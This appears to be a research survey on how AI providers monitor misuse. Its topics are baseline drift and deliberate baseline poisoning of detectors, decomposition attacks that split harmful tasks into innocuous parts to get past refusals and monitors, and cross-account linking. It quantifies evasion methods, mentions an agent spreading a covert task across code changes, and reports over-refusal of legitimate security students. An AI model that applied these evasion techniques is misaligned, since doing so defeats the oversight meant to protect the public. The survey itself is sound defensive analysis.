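A monitor that never updates its baseline soon goes out of date. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) gives the example of sensors in a commercial greenhouse. Plants grow and the heating runs differently from season to season, so a detector trained in winter would flag ordinary summer conditions. The detector therefore retrains periodically on recent readings.

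In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran into the same problem with logs of real chatbot conversations. Khilar's monitor looks for groups of accounts whose questions are unusually similar. Khilar aimed for false alarms in 1% of clean weeks, but thresholds fixed in the early weeks produced them in 12% of later clean weeks.

Relearning fixes this, but the monitor then learns from whatever activity it sees, and any misuse it fails to flag becomes part of the next baseline. In the greenhouse, an intruder could introduce small errors each time the detector retrains, until it accepts conditions that are plainly abnormal. The plants' own growth would help to hide the change. (The greenhouse study analyses this threat but doesn't test it.)

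### How small steps add up

A common way to keep a baseline current is an exponentially weighted average. After each week, the monitor moves the baseline a fixed fraction λ of the way towards that week's activity:

*new baseline = old baseline + λ × (this week's activity − old baseline)*

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the monitor raises an alarm when a week's activity is more than 50% above the baseline. An account starts with a baseline of 100 requests a week, and each week its user sends 40% more than the current baseline. The baseline then rises by 0.2 × 40% = 8% a week.

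| Week | Baseline | Requests sent | Alarm limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 140 | 150 |
| 2 | 108 | 151 | 162 |
| 3 | 117 | 163 | 175 |
| 13 | 252 | 353 | 378 |
| 26 | 685 | 959 | 1,027 |

After half a year, the user sends 959 requests, almost ten times the original baseline, and has never set off the alarm. In week 1, that many requests would have been more than six times the limit.

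Activity that grows by a fraction *g* each week settles at 1 + *g*/λ times the baseline. With an alarm at 50% above the baseline, a user can therefore grow by up to λ/2 a week without triggering it, or 10% when λ is 0.2. Lowering λ to 0.02 would cut this limit to 1% a week, or about 68% a year. But an honest customer whose use grows by 3% a week would then trigger the alarm after about four months, whereas with λ at 0.2 the same customer stays only 15% above the baseline. Any λ high enough to avoid flagging this customer also lets an adversary grow at the same rate without triggering the alarm.

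### Shifting a network's baseline on purpose

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested deliberate baseline shifting on a detector for Abilene, a US research network. The detector looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns behind most of the variation in traffic across the network's links, then flags any five-minute period with too much traffic that doesn't fit those patterns. Each week it retrains on the previous week's traffic, excluding whatever it flagged.

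An adversary who plans a flood can send extra traffic along the same route in advance. The detector then learns that large swings on that route are normal, so the flood fits the pattern.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the fullest results. Nelson simulated a flood in every five-minute period of a week on each of 144 routes. The detector missed 3.67% of the floods when nobody had interfered with its training. After one week of extra traffic that raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%, although the simulated adversary could see traffic at only one entry point. An adversary who knew all the traffic on the network, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38%, but nobody is likely to have that knowledge.

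The researchers also spread the extra traffic over several weeks. When they raised the load by 5% a week, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks. Getting it to miss as many after one week took an increase of about 18%. Since 5% a week compounds to about 16% over three weeks, the slow method saved little traffic overall. Its advantage was the small weekly steps, with the detector discarding only about 5% of the added traffic as abnormal.

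ANTIDOTE, the researchers' alternative detector, is harder to shift because it measures variation with the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). The original detector uses the variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 44 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the 100 to 1,000 raises the standard deviation to about 446 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. An adversary has to control half the data to move the median absolute deviation as far as they like. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold using medians.

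| Interference with training | Recall of the original detector | Recall of ANTIDOTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | about the same |
| 10% more traffic in one week | 72% | about 86% |
| Traffic growing by 2% a week for ten weeks | under 50% | over 80% |

When growth was faster, at 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE did worse for a few weeks and then recovered, because it classified more and more of the added traffic as abnormal and excluded it from its training. The original detector kept getting worse.

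The multi-week tests used simulated traffic that did not drift on its own. The real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the original detector often did badly from one week to the next even without interference. Nelson argues that a detector that fails on stable traffic would probably fail on real traffic too. This argument is reasonable for the original detector, but ANTIDOTE's good multi-week results come from a setting in which the adversary caused every lasting change. Nelson left open whether a strategy designed against ANTIDOTE would do better.

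### How far can an adversary move a baseline?

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved a limit for a simple kind of detector. It represents each web request as a point in space, takes the average of *n* points as the centre, and flags any new point that is more than a fixed radius from the centre. An adversary who wants to get a particular attack past the detector sends requests that lie in the attack's direction but within the radius. Each one pulls the centre a little closer to the attack.

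The difficulty of shifting the baseline depends on how many past points the detector keeps. If it keeps them all, each new one counts for less, and moving the centre by *D* radii takes at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) requests. If its memory has a fixed size, *nD* requests are enough. With *n* = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 requests against full memory and 3,000 against fixed memory. Full memory is safer, but it makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate change.

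A much stronger limit applies if the adversary supplies only a share ν of the new points. Once the centre has moved *D* radii, each of the adversary's points pushes it 1/*n* of a radius further, while each legitimate point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The push and the pull balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so the expected shift never exceeds

*D = ν/(1 − ν)*

An adversary who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, one who controls 20% by 0.25, and one who controls 50% by a full radius. More time doesn't let them move it any further.

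The proof is generous to the adversary in some ways. It assumes that they know exactly how the detector works and what data it holds, though they can only add points, not change or delete existing ones. Other assumptions favour the defender:

- The adversary's share of the traffic stays at ν throughout.
- Legitimate points are independent of one another and come from a distribution that never changes, centred on the original baseline.
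- The radius is fixed, and all legitimate points initially fall inside it.
- The detector keeps learning from every legitimate point, even after the centre has moved so far that it would flag some of them.

Kloft and Laskov dropped the last assumption by adding a safeguard. If the detector starts to flag more than a share α of legitimate points, it stops relearning and returns to a safe baseline. The limit then becomes (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)). With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, the limit is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053, so the safeguard preserves most of the protection. Both limits apply to the average shift, so a single run can go further, although this becomes less likely as *n* grows.

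The researchers tested the theory on real web requests to a German research institute and on 20 types of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an adversary would have needed to control about 5% to 15% of the site's traffic to get them accepted. For one attack, the formula gave a minimum share of 15.2%. In a simulation, that attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

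For an AI provider, the formula gives very different results for a service-wide baseline and a single account's baseline. Someone with 1,000 of a service's million daily sessions controls 0.1% of the data and can barely shift the service's baseline. The same person controls all the data behind their own account's baseline, so ν is 1 and there is no limit on how far they can shift it. A baseline built only from an account's own activity is therefore the easiest to corrupt.

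The assumption that legitimate use never changes is the hardest to accept when the system is a chatbot or a coding agent. If honest users all take up a new tool, they can move the centre much further than a small adversary could, and the formula doesn't cover that.

### Slow growth in a test with chatbot logs

Khilar tested gradual shifting by adding simulated campaigns of 50 accounts each to the chatbot logs. The monitor used recent weeks of activity to set both its baseline and its alarm thresholds. It caught 95% of campaigns that started abruptly but only 12% of those that built up slowly during those weeks. Comparing activity with a frozen reference period raised detection of the gradual campaigns to 44%, but the false alarm rate rose to 5.2%, against a target of 1%.

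The campaign accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test, far more than they would on a large service. By Kloft and Laskov's reasoning, a smaller share should move the baseline less. But a smaller campaign is also harder to find. No detector Khilar tried was both accurate and well calibrated when the campaign's share was 2.5% or less, so a campaign that small may not need to shift the baseline to avoid detection.

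### When reviewers can't keep up

A baseline can also shift gradually because of decisions inside the organisation that runs the monitor. The case of U.S. Bank, one of the larger American banks, is unusually well documented because it ended in a penalty. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until 2014. The bank had about 30 investigators, and an employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts worked was "based solely on staffing levels".

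When the number of alerts is fixed, the threshold for review rises as business grows. If a bank can review 1,000 alerts a month and handles 100,000 transactions, it reviews the most suspicious 1%. If transactions double, it reviews only the most suspicious 0.5%, although nobody has decided to be more tolerant.

U.S. Bank staff regularly reviewed a sample of cases just below the bank's thresholds to measure what it was missing, a practice called below-threshold testing. In November 2011 they concluded that, on average, half the transactions in the previous year's samples had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

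The bank's software also suppressed further alerts from an account for 90 days after an initial alert, however suspicious the new activity was and whether or not the earlier alert had led to a report. A limited review of three of the bank's detection rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

When the bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million in suspicious activity that the alert limits had hidden. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for this and other failures, and separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

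An AI provider could make a similar mistake through retraining. Suppose reviewers have time for only half the alerts, and the system closes the rest as harmless after 30 days. If the provider then trains its classifier on closed cases, the classifier learns that some real misuse is harmless and gives similar requests lower scores. The number of alerts falls, which looks like an improvement.

### When everyone's use changes

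AI agents could raise the baseline of a whole service, because an agent can send far more requests than a person typing. Suppose every account sends 30 requests a day and a rule flags accounts that send more than five times the average, or 150. If a tenth of the accounts switch to agents that send 1,000 requests a day, the average rises to 127 and the limit to 635. The rule would have flagged a script sending 600 requests a day before the switch, but not after it. The fast, sustained activity that exposed the 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty organisations would also be less conspicuous on a service where many accounts run agents.

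There is much less direct evidence of creep in AI providers' own monitors than there is from U.S. Bank. But Khilar found that ordinary use can change quickly. The similarity among honest users' questions doubled between two periods of the same chatbot log, and a monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out from that similarity.

### Defences and their costs

A provider can compare current activity with a fixed reference period, which slow growth can't alter, as well as with last week's activity. But legitimate changes in activity also look like misuse under this comparison, as the false alarms in Khilar's test show, so someone has to replace the reference from time to time and check that the new one contains no misuse. CUSUM has the same weakness when its baseline is fixed. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports that CUSUM gave false positives more than 95% of the time, even without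 drift, when it monitored an AI agent's prediction errors, because the normal level of error was never steady.

One compromise is to combine a fast baseline, which catches sudden jumps, with a slow one, which has a looser limit and catches gradual increases. In the earlier example, a second baseline with λ at 0.02 and an alarm at twice its level would catch the adversary in week 7, when they were sending 222 requests. It would also flag the honest customer growing by 3% a week, but only after more than eight months. The method works best when honest growth is much slower than the growth an adversary needs.

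The provider could also cap how fast a baseline may rise, say at 2% a week. With an alarm at 50% above the baseline, an adversary who started at 100 requests could reach only about 250 after half a year, instead of nearly 1,000. An honest customer whose work suddenly doubled would stay above the limit for about 15 weeks unless a reviewer approved the change. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which halts relearning when false alarms rise, avoids some of this review work, but it depends on a reliable estimate of the false positive rate. They suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, and using it to make that estimate before the detector learns from the data.

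Robust statistics such as ANTIDOTE's perform almost as well as ordinary ones when nobody is interfering. They can't protect an account's own baseline, because the account's user supplies more than half the data. They also barely reflect honest change that starts with a minority of accounts. In the example with agents, the median account still sends 30 requests a day, so a threshold of five times the median would flag every account that had switched to an agent.

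Comparing an account with similar accounts deals with the first of these problems, since a user can rewrite their own history but not their peers'. It also allows for growth shared by the whole group, including growth in misuse. The group has to be large, because an adversary with 20 of 100 equally active accounts has a fifth of the data, enough to move the centre by a quarter of a radius in Kloft and Laskov's model. Some honest customers also have no close peers. In Khilar's tests, a few accounts working through a standard set of mathematics problems, as a company might do to evaluate a model, set off the alarm about as often as a real attempt to copy the model.

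A separate drift detector gives an adversary another target. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors. A provider would therefore have to test its classifier and drift detector together.

For the most serious harms, such as help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a provider can set an absolute limit that doesn't depend on a baseline. A person reviews every request that crosses it, however common such requests become. This works only if the classifier is very accurate, and even then the number of false alerts grows with the service. If the number of reviewers doesn't keep up, the provider will be tempted to raise the limit, as U.S. Bank in effect did. Regular below-threshold testing would show what a higher limit was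 missing, but it takes up the same reviewers' time.

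## Can a monitor recognise a harmful task from its harmless-looking parts?

A monitor can often recognise a harmful task from its parts if it sees them together and in order. Monitors do much worse when they judge each part alone, or when the parts are scattered among hundreds of unrelated requests. Even a monitor that sees every part may be unable to tell what the user wants them for, and some parts may run on a model that nobody monitors.

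### One request, two purposes

A request to check software for common security flaws could come from the software's owner or from someone planning to break in. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) conclude that a provider can't reliably infer intent from the request alone. They gave three leading models two requests that asked for identical actions but had different introductions, and all three models refused one and complied with the other.

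Because malicious users can lie about their purpose, Linder and colleagues propose ignoring it and judging the technical content of a request. They ask how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This should make decisions more consistent, but it doesn't solve task splitting. A small part of an attack contributes little by itself, so it looks acceptable when judged by how much of the attack the model would carry out. Linder and colleagues accept that a provider also needs controls that add up risk across requests.

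Glukhov and colleagues had already argued that someone can infer a forbidden answer from several permitted ones, so checking each answer separately can't guarantee safety. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them can together complete harmful tasks that neither would complete alone.

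### What does splitting a task gain?

To measure this, researchers need questions that strong models refuse and weak models can't answer. An attacker has no reason to split up a question that a strong model will answer directly, or to use a strong model for one that a weak model can answer. Older test sets often fail one of these conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set about hazardous knowledge.

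In 2025, Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to meet both conditions:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones.
2. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which three strong models, all willing to answer, agreed.
3. They kept the 1,227 of these that Claude refused.
4. They kept the ones that two weaker models got wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions, and they made a further set on cybersecurity.

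Agreement among the three models stands in for correctness, so some of the official answers may be wrong.

In the tests, a weak model split each question into parts, put them to a strong model and worked out an answer from the replies. The misuse rate is the share of questions an attacker gets right. Misuse uplift is the misuse rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's rate on its own. The table shows misuse rates for the biology questions.

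| Strong model | Asked directly | Asked in parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 81% |

Splitting helped most against the models that refused most when asked directly. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the parts, but that was enough to get half the questions right. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the direct scores can be worse than guessing, and some of the apparent gain is luck. The weak model's scores, which were close to guessing, are a fairer baseline, and the gain over them is still large. The gain on the cybersecurity questions was modest. With only 50 biology questions, the sampling error could be as much as seven percentage points, so the o3-mini result shows no clear effect.

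When a strong model was willing to answer directly, splitting the question made the final answer less accurate. The gain from splitting therefore comes from avoiding refusals, not from any general advantage of working in small steps.

### Detecting single queries and whole users

On this benchmark, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 before training on split tasks and 0.76 after. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The harmless items were parts of ordinary WMDP questions. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, the corresponding scores were 0.71 and 0.89. Split tasks were therefore harder to detect than jailbreaks, even after the classifier was trained on split tasks.

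The stateful version keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious queries from a user's history of 10 to 400 and asks a model to judge them together. This raised the trained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised that of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Memory seems to help more when the model is capable enough to work out how the queries fit together.

If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, this detector, with an AUC of 0.86, would catch about 60% of harmful users at a false positive rate of 10%, but only about 21% at a rate of 1%. It also did worse when harmless queries made up more of a harmful user's history.

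### Reading the sequence as it grows

A sequential monitor rereads the conversation at each new request and judges whether the requests so far, taken together, serve a harmful goal. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this approach in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They reported that a small model with a carefully written prompt achieved a 93% defence rate and was cheaper and faster than a reasoning model doing the same job.

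Long histories take a lot of computation to monitor because the monitor rereads all earlier requests whenever a new one arrives. After *n* requests of equal length, it has read the equivalent of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 requests, which is 28 for a conversation of seven requests and 80,200 for a history of 400. Storing intermediate results can avoid much of this work, but a provider would still struggle to reread every user's full history with a large model.

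Pramod and colleagues tested the idea again with newer models. They took Chen and colleagues' 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences, with each harmful one split into three to 13 requests, and had a model play the agent's side of the conversation. At a false positive rate of up to 10%, a monitor that read the whole conversation so far caught 95.6% of the harmful conversations, compared with 78.4% for one that read only the agent's latest message. Monitors using versions of Chen and colleagues' prompts caught about 94% or 95%, so the approach works with more than one model, although the two studies measured success differently.

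The monitors were much worse at timing their flags than at catching harmful conversations. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the task. The monitor that caught 95.6% of harmful conversations flagged at most 16.6% of them at the right time. The monitor with the best timing, which first picks out relevant quotations and then scores them, reached 49.5%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds using the test data.

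Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. This is a serious fault if a flag ends the conversation, since the user may not have done anything wrong yet, but it matters much less if the flag only sends the case to a reviewer.

Chen and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated harmless requests into a sequence made the harmful goal harder to recognise. Giving a monitor more history doesn't necessarily solve this. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an AI agent spread a covert task over several changes to a codebase. Monitors that simply read more history missed the task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

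### Whole tasks and split tasks

The harmful tasks in older sets often can't be split into parts that all look harmless. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built DecompBench, a benchmark of harmful tasks that can be split this way. They wrote by hand 101 outline plans in which later steps depend on earlier ones, then filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 individually neutral actions. The resulting 253 tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. An agent carries them out on working databases, code repositories and messaging systems.

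Each task divides into six parts on average. Three safety classifiers that saw the parts without any context labelled about 97% of them harmless. If each part independently has a 3% chance of being flagged, a monitor that reacts to any flagged part would catch only about 17% of six-part tasks.

The researchers tested seven agents on each task, first whole and then in parts, clearing the agent's memory between parts. They counted a split task as refused if the agent declined any part.

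| | Whole task | Split task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused by six of the agents | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Refused by the seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Fully completed by the six | 3% or less | 43–68% |
| Fully completed by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

The six agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026, so this weakness isn't limited to older models. When agents failed to complete a split task, they had usually made a mistake operating the software rather than refused. More capable agents might therefore complete more of these tasks, but results so far are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently because they overthought the work.

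DecompBench measures agents' own refusals and doesn't test a monitor that remembers earlier parts, so it provides no evidence that such a monitor would fail. In its tasks, the effects of each part accumulate in one set of systems, which their owner could inspect. A company that runs an agent on its own database can check what has changed, but an AI provider can't inspect what a user has assembled at home from the AI's answers.

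### Why do the results look so different?

Brown and colleagues' scores can be compared with Pramod and colleagues' because both studies report AUC.

| Study | What the monitor sees | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown and colleagues | One query, after training on the attack | 0.76 |
| Brown and colleagues | Up to 30 of the user's most suspicious queries | 0.86 |
| Pramod and colleagues | The agent's latest message | 0.90 |
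| Pramod and colleagues | The whole conversation so far, in order | 0.96 |

Part of the difference comes from how much of the task reaches the monitor. Suppose a harmful task has seven parts. If they all come in one conversation, a sequential monitor reads all seven in order. If they are scattered at random among 393 harmless queries, the latest 100 queries will contain fewer than two of the parts on average. A memory of the 30 most suspicious queries, ranked by a detector with an AUC of 0.76, would still hold only about two of the parts and 28 harmless queries, on the same bell-curve assumption as before.

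Isak and Dressman tested the effect of context more directly by giving nine models the same parts of two harmful tasks in three ways. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts came in one prompt, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had a separate session. The models judged the requests themselves, with no outside monitor, and refused less often when they saw less of the whole task. Two of the nine showed no meaningful increase in attack success.

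The parts also differ between the studies. Pramod and colleagues' monitor scored 0.90 from one message at a time, which would be very hard if every part looked harmless. In many of their conversations, the agent does something plainly harmful well before the final step. Brown and colleagues tested their detectors on a harder comparison, because the harmless queries also came from questions about hazardous subjects. Their detectors also used older models. The score of 0.96 is therefore a poor guide to how well a sequential monitor would recognise a task in which every step has an ordinary use.

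### What to keep from earlier sessions

When a task is spread over several conversations, a monitor has to find the related parts before it can judge them. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a sequential monitor loses the earlier requests when the user opens a new chat. They propose searching past queries for ones that might serve the same goal and passing the results to a classifier. Ordinary search tools match queries by meaning, but two parts of one project may be about different subjects, so the researchers trained a small search model to match queries by their underlying goal. It did this better than much larger general-purpose models.

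Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user instead of storing old messages. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model checks the assistant's answers and ticks off any components they supplied. Ticks are permanent, and Magnet flags a user who has received a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

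Magnet caught 75% of the harmful cases, compared with 44.6% for the detector that judged each session separately. A third detector, which kept the 20 messages most relevant to known attacks, caught 72%, but a three-point difference is too small to mean much in a test of 336 cases. Magnet's checklist had a clearer advantage when the researchers filled the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while recall for the detector that kept 20 messages fell from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out other evidence.

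Magnet can detect only attacks whose components an expert has already listed. A provider could write such lists for its most serious concerns, but Magnet would miss a new kind of attack until someone listed its components.

### Students, security staff and researchers

A monitor that remembers more also has more chances to wrongly flag an honest user. If half of Isak and Dressman's cases were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about six of 168, compared with three for the detector without memory, but these numbers are too small to compare reliably. The harmless cases also came from ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, so they are weak evidence of how often either detector would flag a security team's legitimate work.

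A checklist whose ticks never expire could do much worse on such work. Suppose an attack has five components, the monitor flags anyone who has used three of them, and an honest security engineer has a 10% chance of needing any given component each month. The monitor would flag under 1% of such engineers in their first month, but 86% within a year. Letting ticks expire would reduce this problem, but the monitor would miss slower misuse.

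Models' own refusals provide better evidence about false alarms. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful. The refusal rate rose to 34.3% for requests about analysing malicious software and 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure. If each request independently had a 12.2% chance of refusal, a student who made 20 requests would have a 93% chance of at least one refusal.

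The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or some other authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Some of this gap could arise because students explained themselves when a request sounded alarming. But when the researchers removed the explanations from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the explanations seem to have made refusals more likely. Newer models may behave differently, and a monitor isn't the same as a model's refusal training. Still, a monitor that treats refusals as evidence of misuse would accumulate evidence against many of these students.

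Pramod and colleagues also made versions of their harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so no harm follows. Monitors designed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these on most models. The researchers count these flags as false alarms, which makes sense if the aim is to stop a dangerous action. A provider trying to detect a misuse campaign might want to record the refused attempt anyway, since the user may return with the task split into smaller pieces.

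Even a full investigation may leave a researcher's purpose unclear. Anthropic could not determine whether some of the biological research it disrupted in 2026 was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026).

### Parts that the provider never sees

A provider can monitor only the parts of a task that users send to its own models. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the weak model that split the questions and assembled the answers was open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it privately. The provider of the strong model saw neither the original question nor the final answer. An attacker could also do the easier parts on the private model. If three of seven parts were done that way, the provider could monitor only the other four, even if it kept a complete record of its traffic.

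Liao and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a similar setup. An open-weight model with its refusals removed turned 600 harmful goals into neutral-sounding questions, put the questions to other models and combined the replies. Those models answered about 90% of the questions without refusal. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of them, but its partial answers often contained something useful. Within two model families, the combined answers from larger models were generally more useful for the harmful goal.

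How much this limits monitoring depends on how capable open-weight models are. Kothamasu and colleagues gave their whole tasks to a small open-weight model without safeguards, which refused none of them but also completed none. That result understates the problem, because much stronger open-weight models are available. GLM-5.3, for example, was one of the six agents that refused most whole tasks but completed at least 43% of the split ones. Brown and colleagues note that modest further training can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards might complete some of the whole tasks, with no provider monitoring its use.

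When Brown and colleagues wrote, open-weight models had historically been at least six months behind the best closed ones, and the gap was closing. As it closes, providers will see fewer parts of a harmful task, but their models will also contribute less to it, though they could still help through faster hardware or better tools. Misusers are most likely to send a provider the parts that open-weight models can't yet do well, so it makes sense to monitor those abilities most closely and to update which ones are monitored whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out.

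## Can a monitor connect related activity across many accounts?

A monitor can connect activity across many accounts if the accounts behave alike or their requests show signs of a shared goal. Facebook linked millions of accounts by their behaviour in 2013. Linking accounts by the content of their requests is newer, and in simulated traffic it helped but still missed many campaigns. Both methods can also link innocent people who share a workplace or a course. In 2026, AI companies expanded a different approach, making extra accounts harder to get.

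### Accounts that act in step

Selling fake "likes" on a social network takes thousands of accounts, and each may do too little to stand out. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which Facebook used to find such accounts. One operator usually runs many accounts from a few machines and works to a customer's deadline, so the accounts tend to do the same things at about the same time. In one case, 450 accounts advertising diet pills uploaded spam photos for a week from a small set of internet addresses.

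SynchroTrap links accounts as follows:

1. Record the time of each action and either the internet address it came from or its target, such as a page that the account liked.
2. Treat two accounts' actions as a match if they share the address or target and happen close together, for example within an hour.
3. Over a period such as a week, divide the number of matches by the total number of actions, counting each match once. Two accounts with ten actions each, eight of them matching, score 8/12, or 0.67. With one match they would score 1/19, or 0.05.
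4. Link every pair of accounts that scores above a threshold. Accounts joined directly or through other accounts form a cluster.
5. Discard clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, which are more likely to be innocent.

Facebook had over 600 million daily users, so checking every pair of accounts would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. SynchroTrap avoids most of these by comparing only accounts that share an address or a target.

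In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff checked random samples of accounts from five kinds of activity and confirmed that 99.0% were malicious for page likes, 99.7% for Instagram follows and 100% for the other three. In the three areas where Facebook already had other detectors, about 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap found were new discoveries. Nobody knows what share of all malicious accounts it caught.

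An operator could try to avoid matches by spreading the work over more time or more addresses. Cao and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many accounts could then use one address or target undetected, but with 168 one-hour windows in a week, that limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is far too high to be useful. In practice, operators can spread the work only so far, because addresses cost money and customers who have paid for followers by a certain date won't wait.

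This method is well suited to detecting distillation, where thousands of accounts send an AI provider similar prompts on similar schedules. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes a system that can identify accounts controlled by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, even if they post nothing malicious. But ten accounts that work on different pieces of one task may have no actions in common, and a rule that ignores clusters of under 200 would miss them.

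### Linking requests by meaning

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 looks for accounts working on related things, whether or not they act at the same time. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, in this case a small language model, reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
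3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations, whichever users they came from. The request joins the clusters it most resembles, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations. The monitor adds up the highest few scores and orders a review if the total passes a threshold and enough of the scores are at least moderately high. It also orders a review if the new request looks very suspicious by itself.
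5. A language model reads the new request alongside the cluster's most suspicious conversations and decides whether to allow it. Its instructions give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

Suppose the monitor refuses any request that scores 0.9 or higher, and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores total at least 2.5. If five accounts each send one request scoring 0.55, the monitor won't refuse any of them, but their total of 2.75 triggers a review. If the monitor added up every score in a cluster, popular subjects would trigger reviews even when every request was harmless, since 10,000 requests scoring 0.01 each total 100. Adding only the five highest scores mostly avoids this. But if the monitor mistakenly gave 1% of those harmless requests a score of 0.55, the cluster would contain 100 of them, and five are enough to trigger a review.

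Clusters also reduce the computation needed. Regrouping a million conversations for each new request would mean comparing about 500 billion pairs, and comparing the request with every earlier conversation would take a million comparisons. If the monitor has already sorted the conversations into 5,000 clusters, it needs only 5,000 comparisons. The language model's review is slow, but few requests reach it, so for about 99% of traffic the delay is close to that of the standard monitor alone. The total computation is still considerable, because the standard monitor reads everything, and if one request in 100 needs a review, a service with a million requests a day has to run 10,000 reviews.

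### Results on simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built a program in which one AI model splits hacking-competition tasks among separate sessions of a stronger model. They hid 50 of these attacks in public records of coding agents and web assistants, with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. They repeated the test five times, with a new set of harmless conversations each time.

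| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the stricter setting, the stateful monitor caught as many campaigns as the standard monitor while refusing about half as many harmless conversations. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

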